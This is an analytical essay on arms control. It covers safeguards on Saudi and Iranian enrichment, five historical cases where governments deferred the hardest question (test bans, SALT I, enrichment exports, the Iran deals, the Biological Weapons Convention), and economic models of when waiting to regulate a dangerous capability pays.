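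However, the Arms Control Association reads those powers as applying only at the sites of joint work, and a country that wanted to break the rules would have good reason to do so elsewhere. The rest of Saudi Arabia would still be under ordinary safeguards, which have the weakness that led the IAEA to write the protocol.

The timing makes this worse, because no joint enrichment plant will exist during the two-year study and there will be little to use the new powers on. Any risk in those two years comes from activities outside the partnership, where the bilateral safeguards are weakest. There is no public evidence that Saudi Arabia has such a secret programme, but safeguards exist so that other governments don't have to take its absence on trust.

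Alexander Bollfrass, a nuclear expert at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, told AP that Washington seemed willing, at least in theory, to transfer highly sensitive technology with less oversight than one would expect. His criticism is fair. The bilateral safeguards could usefully supplement the protocol at an enrichment plant, where extra scrutiny makes sense, but they are a poor replacement for it. To match the protocol, they would have to give the IAEA information and access across the whole country, and it would then be simpler for Saudi Arabia to adopt the protocol itself.

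### What inspectors can no longer see in Iran

Iran shows how much inspections depend on access. Inspectors there began losing it well before the bombing. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. They could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there.

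Inspectors lost that access as well in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, and Iran let inspectors into some undamaged facilities, including the Tehran Research Reactor, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed facilities, and in November it terminated the Cairo agreement. Since the second war began in February 2026, inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

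Bomb damage explains only part of the inspectors' lack of access in Iran. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and by the IAEA's count in June 2026, the strikes a year earlier had left 13 of them unaffected. Three of those 13 were reactor units at Bushehr. Inspectors could not enter the other ten unaffected facilities, just as they could not enter the damaged ones.

In the same report, the agency said it could no longer verify the size of Iran's uranium stockpile, its inventory of centrifuges, or whether Iran had suspended enrichment and reprocessing. In its next major report, on 13 November, the agency still could not locate the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, or another 8,599.6 kilograms at lower levels, according to The Business Times. At 60%, the first amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

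Inspectors have also never seen Iran's fourth enrichment facility, at Isfahan. Iran declared it in 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026).

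Grossi wrote in the November report that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". He was admitting that the agency did not know, not accusing Iran of diversion. In June he had described a widespread impression that the highly enriched uranium was still where it had been before the strikes. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* also stated that the stock had probably survived. This may well be right, but an impression is a weak basis for an agreement when the material is enough for ten bombs.

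Governments can also learn about a nuclear programme from satellite images and spies. In February 2026 the agency saw in commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly driving around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels and Iran refused. Such images can reveal activity, but they don't show what was in the vehicles. Spies may know more, though other governments cannot easily check what they report.

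Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, defends its refusal by arguing that the IAEA cannot demand inspections of sites under attack while it declines to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi suspects that a visit to the damaged sites would be used to measure how well American weapons had worked, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Military action followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026, and Washington has offered a $20 million reward for information about the programme.

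Iran's legal obligation remains despite this, and the IAEA insists that a country cannot suspend it. But this also suggests that the timely-warning calculation leaves out one condition. The inspected country has to believe that letting inspectors in will not make an attack more likely. Otherwise it will fear that the information that reassures the other side could also be used to choose targets.

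### Why a lost baseline is hard to rebuild

Even if Iran reopened every site, inspectors could not simply carry on from where they stopped. Nuclear accounting is a running balance, so each new figure depends on the last one checked. Of the 440.9 kilograms, inspectors had verified 432.9, and the agency estimated the rest from information Iran provided and the plants' past operating records.

Suppose Iran presented 400 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium and said this was all it had left. Inspectors could weigh it quickly and accurately, but about 41 kilograms would be missing. Although that is less than a tenth of the stock, it is almost exactly one significant quantity, the approximate amount for which the possibility of a bomb cannot be ruled out. The missing uranium might be under rubble, scattered by the bombing or moved to a secret site, and Iranian officials might not know which.

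Iran would first submit the special report that its safeguards agreement requires after an event such as an attack, which it has still not done. Inspectors could then compare the report with old operating records, measure what remained and take samples from the ruins. This would probably give them a range for the amount of uranium rather than a single number. If the range was wider than 25 kilograms of uranium-235, they could not rule out that enough for a bomb had gone missing.

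Centrifuges are a worse problem, because for almost six years nobody outside Iran has been able to check how many it makes. Each gap also makes the other more serious. A few dozen kilograms of missing uranium would be less alarming if inspectors knew that every working centrifuge was in a place they could visit.

The freeze in the June memorandum therefore had no measured starting point, and it did not last. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, three weeks after it was signed, according to the condensed Persian text of the November report on the Iranian news site Tabnak. On 19 July an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that the United States had stopped carrying out all its commitments and that Iran was taking measures in return.

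Grossi wants to take gradual technical steps towards inspections without waiting for a political settlement. But Iran, Russia and China told the IAEA board in November that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had received credible guarantees, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Iran's wish for security is understandable, but a settlement signed before inspections would set limits on a stock of enriched uranium whose size none of the other parties knows.

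## What happened when earlier agreements left the hardest part for later?

Governments have often settled part of an arms problem and promised to come back to the rest. Of five well-documented cases, only one led within ten years to rules that still apply, and that case concerned exports that suppliers seldom made anyway. The other four led to a test ban that never entered into force, thousands of extra warheads, a collapsed deal with Iran and a ban on biological weapons that still has no inspectors.

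### The test ban of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal. The three governments said in the preamble that they sought an end to all test explosions "for all time", but they set no date. American negotiator Averell Harriman had told Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that Washington would accept the partial ban "as a first step", according to a telegram in the *Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

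The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because the negotiators could not agree on how to check them. A test in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but the tremors from an underground test resemble those of a small earthquake. In 1958 scientists from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. But when a signal was ambiguous, inspectors might have to visit the site. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American records, traces how the talks then stalled over the number of visits.

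The United States at first wanted 20 on-site inspections a year, to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. It later considered eight to ten inspections enough, and in April 1963 it and Britain formally proposed seven, according to ACDA, the US government's arms control agency at the time. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev had offered two or three, but he withdrew that offer on 15 July 1963.

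The two sides were only two or three visits a year apart, but both had motives that had little to do with earthquakes. President Eisenhower had seen inspections as a way to open up Soviet society. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev thought more than three a year amounted to spying. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The two sides also had not agreed on how inspectors would work. For a time, American officials relied on new data that exaggerated the difficulty of telling tests from earthquakes, which made the technical case for delay look stronger than it was.

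The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which Burr and Montford count as a significant public health success, although France and China went on testing in the atmosphere. It did little to slow weapons development. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty on condition that the White House meet their demands on further testing, so Washington in effect obtained the partial ban by committing to the tests that remained legal. Underground testing became routine, and the nuclear powers carried out roughly 1,500 such tests in all, most of them after 1963. The public probably had less reason to press for a complete ban once there was less fallout to worry about.

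The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, 33 years after the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Its members have since built most of a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations. The treaty also provides for the on-site inspections that Kennedy and Khrushchev argued over, but these cannot begin until it enters into force, which requires 44 named countries to ratify it. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The treaty has probably influenced behaviour anyway, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons in the 25 years after it opened for signature.

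The 1963 decision to defer a ban on underground nuclear tests is hard to call a mistake, because the realistic alternative was probably no treaty. But the treaty did not make those tests less attractive to the governments that signed it, and they could keep testing without breaking their promise to continue negotiating.

### SALT I and the missiles with several warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded two agreements from their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known together as SALT I. One severely limited defences against ballistic missiles. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of land-based and submarine launchers for long-range missiles for five years while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet*, 2022). The freeze stopped a rapid Soviet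 build-up that had already given the Soviet Union more land-based missiles than the United States.

The freeze did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. By then, American engineers had developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the start of the talks had slipped from autumn 1968 to late 1969, and in that year the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union.

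Each side then proposed the limits that suited it. Washington wanted to stop testing and deployment, which would have preserved its lead. Moscow wanted to stop production and deployment, which would have let its engineers keep testing until they caught up, and it refused on-site inspections. This account comes from *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972), briefing notes of uncertain origin that defend the American position and present Washington as the side that tried to secure limits. But *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) records that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had already rejected a complete ban on MIRV testing and deployment. Neither government, then, seems to have wanted a ban badly enough to give up its own advantage.

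Some American officials thought the question might resolve itself, because with strict limits on missile defences, neither side would need more offensive weapons to get through them. The argument was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. By the count in the briefing notes, the new missiles would take the American Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 (550 missiles with three warheads each and 450 with one), while the number of launchers stayed at 1,000. The Soviet Union began to deploy its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads, and the United States came to worry about a technology in which it had led.

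Over the next decade the two countries added 12,000 warheads to their arsenals, according to the Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*. The figure has no breakdown, so it is best treated as a rough total, and it doesn't show how many of the warheads were due to the gap in the agreement. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a Wilson Center history of the talks, argues that SALT I itself spurred the arms race. The deferral cannot have started the buildup, because the United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, two years before the agreement. But once both governments had frozen launchers, adding warheads was the obvious way to expand.

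The delay also made limits on MIRVs harder to verify. Other countries can watch a missile test from a distance and see how many warheads the missile releases. After testing ends, a missile with three warheads looks much like a missile with one unless someone opens it. A test ban was therefore easiest to check before either side had finished testing, and by 1972 one side had finished.

In 1974, Kissinger conceded that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs before it arrived. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in 1979. It capped missiles that carried MIRVs, but the Senate never approved it. The first treaty to require cuts in deployed strategic warheads came in 1991, 19 years after the Interim Agreement.

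### The pause on enrichment exports

In February 2004, after investigators had exposed A.Q. Khan's smuggling network, President George W. Bush proposed that nuclear suppliers stop selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country without working plants of its own. That June, the Group of Eight (G8), made up of seven rich democracies and Russia, agreed only to a one-year commitment in its *G-8 Action Plan on Nonproliferation* "not to inaugurate new initiatives" to transfer the technology to additional states. The members hoped to have permanent rules in place by their next summit.

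The permanent rules were the hard part, because they had to come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where a single member can block a decision. McGoldrick (2011), in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*, gives the fullest account of what followed. Most members rejected a ban and preferred a list of conditions that any buyer could meet. They then disagreed about the conditions:

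- Canada wanted to be able to buy centrifuge technology and improve it, so it opposed a rule that suppliers transfer enrichment only as a "black box".
- Argentina and Brazil objected to making the Additional Protocol compulsory.
- Turkey opposed a test of regional stability, for fear that suppliers would apply it to Turkey.
- South Africa resisted any condition beyond membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

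Few of the countries without the technology had shown serious interest in acquiring it soon. They mainly wanted to keep the option open, and some had long records of supporting nonproliferation. Governments may stubbornly resist a rule even when they have no plans to do what it forbids.

The G8 extended the one-year pause in July 2005 after the suppliers failed to agree, as the Arms Control Association's *No Consensus on Nuclear Supply Rules* reported. The United States gave up its demand for a ban in 2008, and by that November the suppliers had a draft known as the "clean text". In 2009 the G8 members decided to apply the draft themselves until the larger group finished its work, and they renewed that promise in 2010, according to The Hindu.

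The pause seems to have held. The transfers McGoldrick lists from those years, such as Russian centrifuges for China, went to countries that already had the technology. However, the G8 Research Group's *Interim Compliance Report* (2005) marked Russia as the only member not complying. That was an early assessment, and McGoldrick found less evidence of official Russian involvement in sensitive Iranian work after 2000 than before.

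In June 2011 the suppliers adopted their new rules by consensus. A buyer must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, comply with it, accept comprehensive safeguards and conclude an agreement with the supplier, among other conditions. Hibbs (2011) explains in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* that, to reach consensus, the members removed the test of whether a buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for enrichment, though they let each supplier consider any factor it thought relevant. They also made the wording on the Additional Protocol vague enough for Brazil and Argentina to accept. In 2004 the G8 had wanted the protocol to become a standard condition of nuclear supply by the end of 2005, but that question was still open in 2011. The vague wording matters again now that Saudi Arabia, which also has not adopted the protocol, has a route to enrichment.

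This was the most successful of the five deferrals, and also the easiest. Only a few governments held the technology, and Hibbs notes that suppliers had made very few willing transfers since 1978, so they gave up little by continuing to refuse. The pause had no effect on countries that obtained the technology in other ways. Iran suspended enrichment in late 2004 under a separate deal with Britain, France and Germany but resumed it in early 2006. North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant shortly before the suppliers finished the new rules.

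### Iran, from the interim deal to snapback

In November 2013 Iran agreed on a Joint Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran stopped enriching above 5%, diluted or converted its uranium enriched to 20%, and stopped adding centrifuges. Inspectors could visit the main enrichment plants daily. In return Iran got limited relief from sanctions, including some of its own frozen money, released in instalments.

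The plan left open how much enrichment Iran could keep in the long run and when the main sanctions would end. Negotiators had failed to settle these questions for a decade, and they needed to stop the programme from growing while they tried again. They planned to finish within six months, but the talks took about 18. Iran kept to the main limits during the talks, and in July 2015 the same countries concluded the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action.

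The 2013 plan is hard to fault as an interim measure. Inspectors had measured the starting point and could check the freeze every day, and either side could stop if the other did. The paying side handed over its money gradually, so it never had to trust Iran for long. Turani (2026) pointed out in *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US* that the hurried wartime memorandum of June 2026 was a very different kind of agreement.

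The 2015 agreement also put off a decision, though less openly. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and for ten years it could run only about 5,000 centrifuges at its main plant. The limits were meant to keep breakout time at a year or more for the first decade, after which they would lapse one by one. The agreement did not settle what kind of programme Iran should have in the 2030s. By default, Iran could then enrich like any other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters thought 15 years was long enough for relations to change, while opponents replied that Iran only had to wait for the limits to expire.

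The negotiators also had to decide who would judge a violation. Russia or China could be expected to veto new sanctions in the UN Security Council, so the negotiators agreed on a "snapback" that would restore the old ones automatically. If a member of the agreement formally complained of serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return unless the council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a veto could bring the sanctions back but could not block them. The power to use the snapback would end in October 2025.

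In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for another year and then began to exceed them. The 3.67% cap on enrichment was due to last until 2031, but by April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. The withdrawal brought forward by almost ten years much of what critics of the expiry dates had worried Iran would do when the cap expired.

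The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, but most of the Security Council held that a country that had left the agreement had lost the right to use it. Britain, France and Germany used it on 28 August 2025, after the first round of bombing and seven weeks before the power expired. The UN sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China called the step illegal, and in October they declared that the whole arrangement had ended.

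The snapback worked as designed but saved very little. It penalized Iranian violations, and the agreement had no comparable penalty for an American withdrawal. The snapback's expiry date also hindered diplomacy in the final weeks, because the three European governments had to use their strongest remaining threat or lose it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Its members may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

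That wording makes the ban depend on purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, and the convention sets no amount above which the bacteria become illegal. The IAEA can treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the quantity that matters, but nobody has found an equivalent for bacteria because they multiply. A culture that doubles every half hour grows about a millionfold in ten hours if it has room and food, so in principle one gram could become a tonne overnight. A government can therefore destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it later from a vial, and it may do so in the same tanks it uses to make vaccines.

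The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention left chemical weapons and verification unsettled. Britain had suggested in 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons first, because armies valued chemical weapons more and would be slower to give them up. Article IX therefore commits members to continue negotiating a chemical weapons ban. The convention also created no inspectorate and required no regular declarations. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation.

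The parties promised to return to the question of chemical weapons, but not to verification. The convention only called for a conference after five years to review how it was working. The Soviet Union had long opposed on-site inspections, and the United States did not insist on them. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. If they were right, cheating would bring little benefit, so a treaty without verification seemed acceptable.

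The Soviet leadership did not share that view of the weapons' value. Although the Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, it greatly expanded its programme after signing. By the mid-1970s it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose real civilian work on drugs and vaccines served as cover. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

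An anthrax outbreak that began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979 killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory and asked Moscow for an explanation, but it had no right to send investigators. Western scientists argued about the case for years, and some found the meat story plausible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson could not investigate on the spot until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The researchers mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most of the locations lay in a narrow strip that ran from the military compound in the direction the wind had blown on 2 April 1979.

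An accident that killed dozens of people in a large city went unexplained for 13 years. After a delay that long, no plausible response could be fast enough to meet the timely-warning condition. Governments learned of the wider programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Insiders can reveal what satellites and instruments miss, but governments cannot rely on a defector arriving in time. Even after Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme, a scheme of mutual visits between Russia, Britain and the United States broke down, and foreign inspectors never entered Russia's main military biological sites.

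Inspectors in Iraq came closest to doing for biology what the IAEA does for uranium. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN gave them the right to go almost anywhere. Iraq denied producing biological weapons, but the inspectors found from foreign suppliers' records that it had bought some 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Its hospitals needed only a small fraction of that, and about 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for weapons. Inspectors can therefore sometimes track an input even when they cannot count the weapons themselves. But the work took four years, in a defeated country, with powers that no government has accepted voluntarily. A smaller programme might have bought too little growth medium for anyone to notice.

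The members of the convention tried to add verification after the Cold War. A group of experts examined 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that no single one would be enough, although some could help in combination. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant sites, such as biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random to encourage honest declarations, and it could have investigated suspected violations at short notice.

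The United States rejected the text of the protocol in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat, who could leave a site undeclared or clean it before visitors arrived. They also argued that visits would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. Both objections have some force, but inspections strict enough to meet the first would make the second worse. Supporters replied that the protocol was never supposed to provide certainty. It would have made cheating harder and given governments a right to ask questions, which they had needed and lacked after Sverdlovsk.

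A few weeks later the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ plant made from commercial parts. The officials involved described this as research for defence, and it may well have been, but a foreign inspector would have had trouble telling. The projects help to explain why Washington did not want inspections and why other governments might have wanted them.

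In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference broke up without agreement. By 2004 governments' expectations had fallen. In their plan that year, the G8 leaders supported inspections on demand for chemical weapons "if necessary", but for biological weapons they asked mainly for national laws with criminal penalties. Since the 2001 conference, members have held regular expert meetings and exchanged declarations, though many members never submit theirs. In 2022 they set up another working group with verification on its agenda.

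The chemical question that the same convention had put off turned out much better. Governments concluded a Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, which created an organisation with its own inspectors. By 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. The end of the Cold War made that agreement possible, but the biological negotiations took place in the same decade, so it does not explain the difference. Chemical arsenals consisted of thousands of tonnes of material that inspectors could weigh and watch being destroyed. The comparison is imperfect, because the biological protocol also happened to come before a new and sceptical American administration. Still, it is the best evidence from these cases that a deferred question is easier to settle well when there is something inspectors can count.

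None of this shows that governments should have refused to sign in 1972. Even if they had refused, the Soviet Union would hardly have accepted inspectors, and it might have built the same programme without a treaty. The convention also helped to make germ weapons so disreputable that no government now openly claims a right to them. But it gave its other members false reassurance. For almost 20 years the Soviet Union broke its promise on an enormous scale, and they could not check whether it was complying.

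### How much can five cases show?

Five cases are too few to give a success rate, and these five are skewed towards failure. Historians and arms control experts return to SALT I and the Soviet biological weapons programme because so much went wrong, while deferrals that work tend to get less attention. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, set aside seven countries' territorial claims without settling them, and the arrangement still holds more than 60 years later. Four of the five cases also depended on relations between the United States and one hostile government, so they may not tell us much about deferrals between friendly countries.

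The cases support some narrower conclusions. When the default allowed the disputed activity, as with underground tests and multiple warheads, governments did a great deal of it before they returned to the question. The side that was ahead usually had the least interest in reopening it, even when it was about to lose its lead. When the default prohibited the activity and others could detect violations, as in the enrichment pause and the Iranian freeze of 2013, the restriction mostly held. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew despite a complete ban, so a strict default achieved little when nobody could check compliance.

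American politics did as much damage as foreign cheating. The Senate blocked the comprehensive test ban and never approved SALT II, and new presidents rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 and left the Iran agreement in 2018. In each case, negotiators had already spent years on the deferred question and reached an answer.

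## When does waiting pay?

A government cannot tell from the historical cases whether a particular delay will turn out well. Economists' general answer to part of the problem is that waiting is worthwhile if it brings information that could change the decision and the choice is still open when the information arrives.

### The value of keeping an option open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this idea to building on wild land. A government that leaves the land alone can still build on it later, but it cannot bring the wilderness back once it has built. If it will later learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, which economists call *quasi-option value* or option value. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

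Suppose the land is worth 100 with buildings on it. If it is left wild, it is worth either 180 or nothing, with equal chances, perhaps because nobody knows yet whether its plants have medical uses. The wild land is worth 90 on average, so a government that had to decide today would build and get 100. A government that could wait to find out would build only if the wild land turned out to be worth nothing. On average it would get 140, half of 180 plus half of 100. The option to wait is worth 40, less whatever the buildings would have earned in the meantime.

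The general formula is:

*option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])*

Here E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the result of learning before choosing, and the second is the result of choosing now, based on today's averages. The first is never smaller than the second.

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for companies deciding when to build a factory. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the two theories are mathematically the same, and that in both, postponing has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting. In simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986), it was often best for a company to wait until a project's benefits were twice its costs.

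Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stressed that building at once can still be right, even if it can't be undone, when the immediate benefits are large enough. Option value may also matter less than the ordinary costs and benefits. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but made much less difference than properly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. There are few such estimates, so this may not hold elsewhere.

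### When waiting also does damage

In the land example, nothing happens to the wilderness while the government waits. Deferring permission for a capability works in much the same way, but if a ban is deferred, the capability can spread in the meantime.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, studied this second situation for pollution. Society cannot recover the money it spends on a clean-up policy, which is a reason to wait, but pollution does lasting damage, which is a reason to act. In his example, the policy costs $2 billion and the pollution does $20 of damage per ton each year. After ten years, that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability.

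In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, acting immediately has a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years is better by $87 million, because society then avoids paying for the policy if the damage turns out to be low. This result is sensitive to how quickly the pollution disappears naturally. When Pindyck halved that rate, from 2% to 1% a year, acting immediately was better by $162 million.

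Pindyck then widened the range of possible damage to between nothing and $40 a ton, keeping the same average, and the advantage of waiting rose to $506 million. It rose even though the worst case had become worse, because in that case society adopts the policy after ten years anyway. The gain from waiting therefore depends on how much it saves in the good case. The argument applies poorly to technologies that can cause mass harm, because the model does not include a disaster that could happen during the ten years and make the later decision irrelevant.

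### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a less hopeful version of the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

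Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution from leaded petrol. Today the harm is well known, but roads, suburbs and jobs depend on cars. He called this process entrenchment. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) explains that it happens because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

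Collingridge's dilemma is a serious problem for option value, which assumes that information arrives while the choice remains open. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that the effects of a technology often become evident only once people deploy it and scale it up. Fisher and Hanemann call this *dependent learning*, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. If people can learn about a technology only by using it, waiting teaches them nothing, and the case for using it a little is stronger. A few test wells may be enough to learn from, and a few test centrifuges might be too, but running the centrifuges would also teach the host country's engineers the skill that a ban was meant to withhold.

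Fisher and Hanemann thought that separate research could answer most questions about environmental harm. Such research can also answer some questions about dangerous technologies. For example, a government doesn't have to build an enrichment plant to study whether inspectors could monitor one.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and are easy and cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he favoured systems of many small units over a few large ones, because they leave more options open. Favouring small units could backfire for a dangerous capability, since inspectors can watch a few large plants much more easily than many small ones.

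Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some ability to predict the harm. He also thinks most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma less absolute. The value of a deferral then depends on whether knowledge of the technology grows faster than the technology becomes entrenched.

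### An interim deal can change the next one

So far the decision maker has been a single government or company. When two governments negotiate, an interim deal can also change how strong each will be in the next round.

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that states may fail to reach a deal they both prefer to war because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. In a 1996 draft, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, he considered cases in which states bargain over something that is itself a source of strength, such as a weapons programme.

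A made-up example shows why this is hard to solve. Two governments share benefits worth 100 a year, and each can currently insist on 50. An interim deal lets one of them continue a military programme for a year, after which it will be able to insist on 70. The other government could instead stop the programme now with sanctions and keep its 50, but each side would take a one-time loss of 15.

The second government would get 535 over 11 years by imposing sanctions. Under the interim deal it would get 50 in the first year and 30 in each of the next ten, or 350 in total. The first government could promise never to ask for more than 50. Both would be better off if it kept that promise, since neither would lose the 15 from sanctions, but the first government would have little reason to keep it once it was stronger. It also can't make up for the second government's later losses in advance, because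 that would mean giving it at least 235 in the first year, when there is only 100 to share.

An interim deal can keep either side from getting stronger during the talks if it limits the programme itself, as the Iranian freeze of 2013 did. The other side has to be able to check the limit, because a secret programme shifts the balance of power just the same.

Fearon's 1998 article *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* helps explain why governments like interim deals despite this risk. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to bargain hard over its terms, because the terms will bind them for longer. A short agreement is therefore easier to reach, but the states still have to negotiate a long-term one when it ends, and that may be no easier than before.

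### A simple model of waiting

The following model combines the main considerations. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of any real technology's risk.

A government doesn't know whether a new capability is dangerous. The probability that it is dangerous is *q*, and in that case it does harm *H* if it spreads. Controls cost *C* and work with probability *e*. If the government waits, it learns whether the capability is dangerous and pays for controls only if it is. But with probability *s* the capability has by then spread for good, and controls are useless. The average costs are:

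- **Control now:** *C + q(1 − e)H*
- **Never control:** *qH*
- **Wait:** *q[(1 − s)(C + (1 − e)H) + sH]*

Suppose a capability has a 30% chance of being dangerous and would cause harm of 100 if it were, while controls cost 20 and have a 90% chance of working. Controlling it now has an expected cost of 23, which is 20 for the controls plus 3 for the chance that the capability is dangerous and the controls fail. Never controlling it has an expected cost of 30. If the chance of irreversible spread during the wait is 5%, waiting has an expected cost of only about 10, mainly because there is a 70% chance that the government will find it needs no controls.

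Waiting gets more expensive as the chance of spread rises:

| Chance of irreversible spread during the wait | Cost of waiting, controls 90% effective | Cost of waiting, controls fully effective |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.1 | 7.2 |
| 25% | 14.3 | 12.0 |
| 50% | 19.5 | 18.0 |
| 75% | 24.8 | 24.0 |
| *For comparison: control now* | *23.0* | *20.0* |
| *For comparison: never control* | *30.0* | *30.0* |

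Subtracting one formula from the other shows where the balance tips. Waiting is cheaper than controlling now as long as:

*(1 − q)C > qs(eH − C)*

The left side is the money saved if the capability turns out to be harmless, and the right side is the extra loss if it is dangerous and has spread before the government acts. With fully effective controls, the inequality becomes 14 > 24*s*, so controlling now is better once *s*, the chance of spread, exceeds about 58%. With controls that work 90% of the time, the threshold is about 67%.

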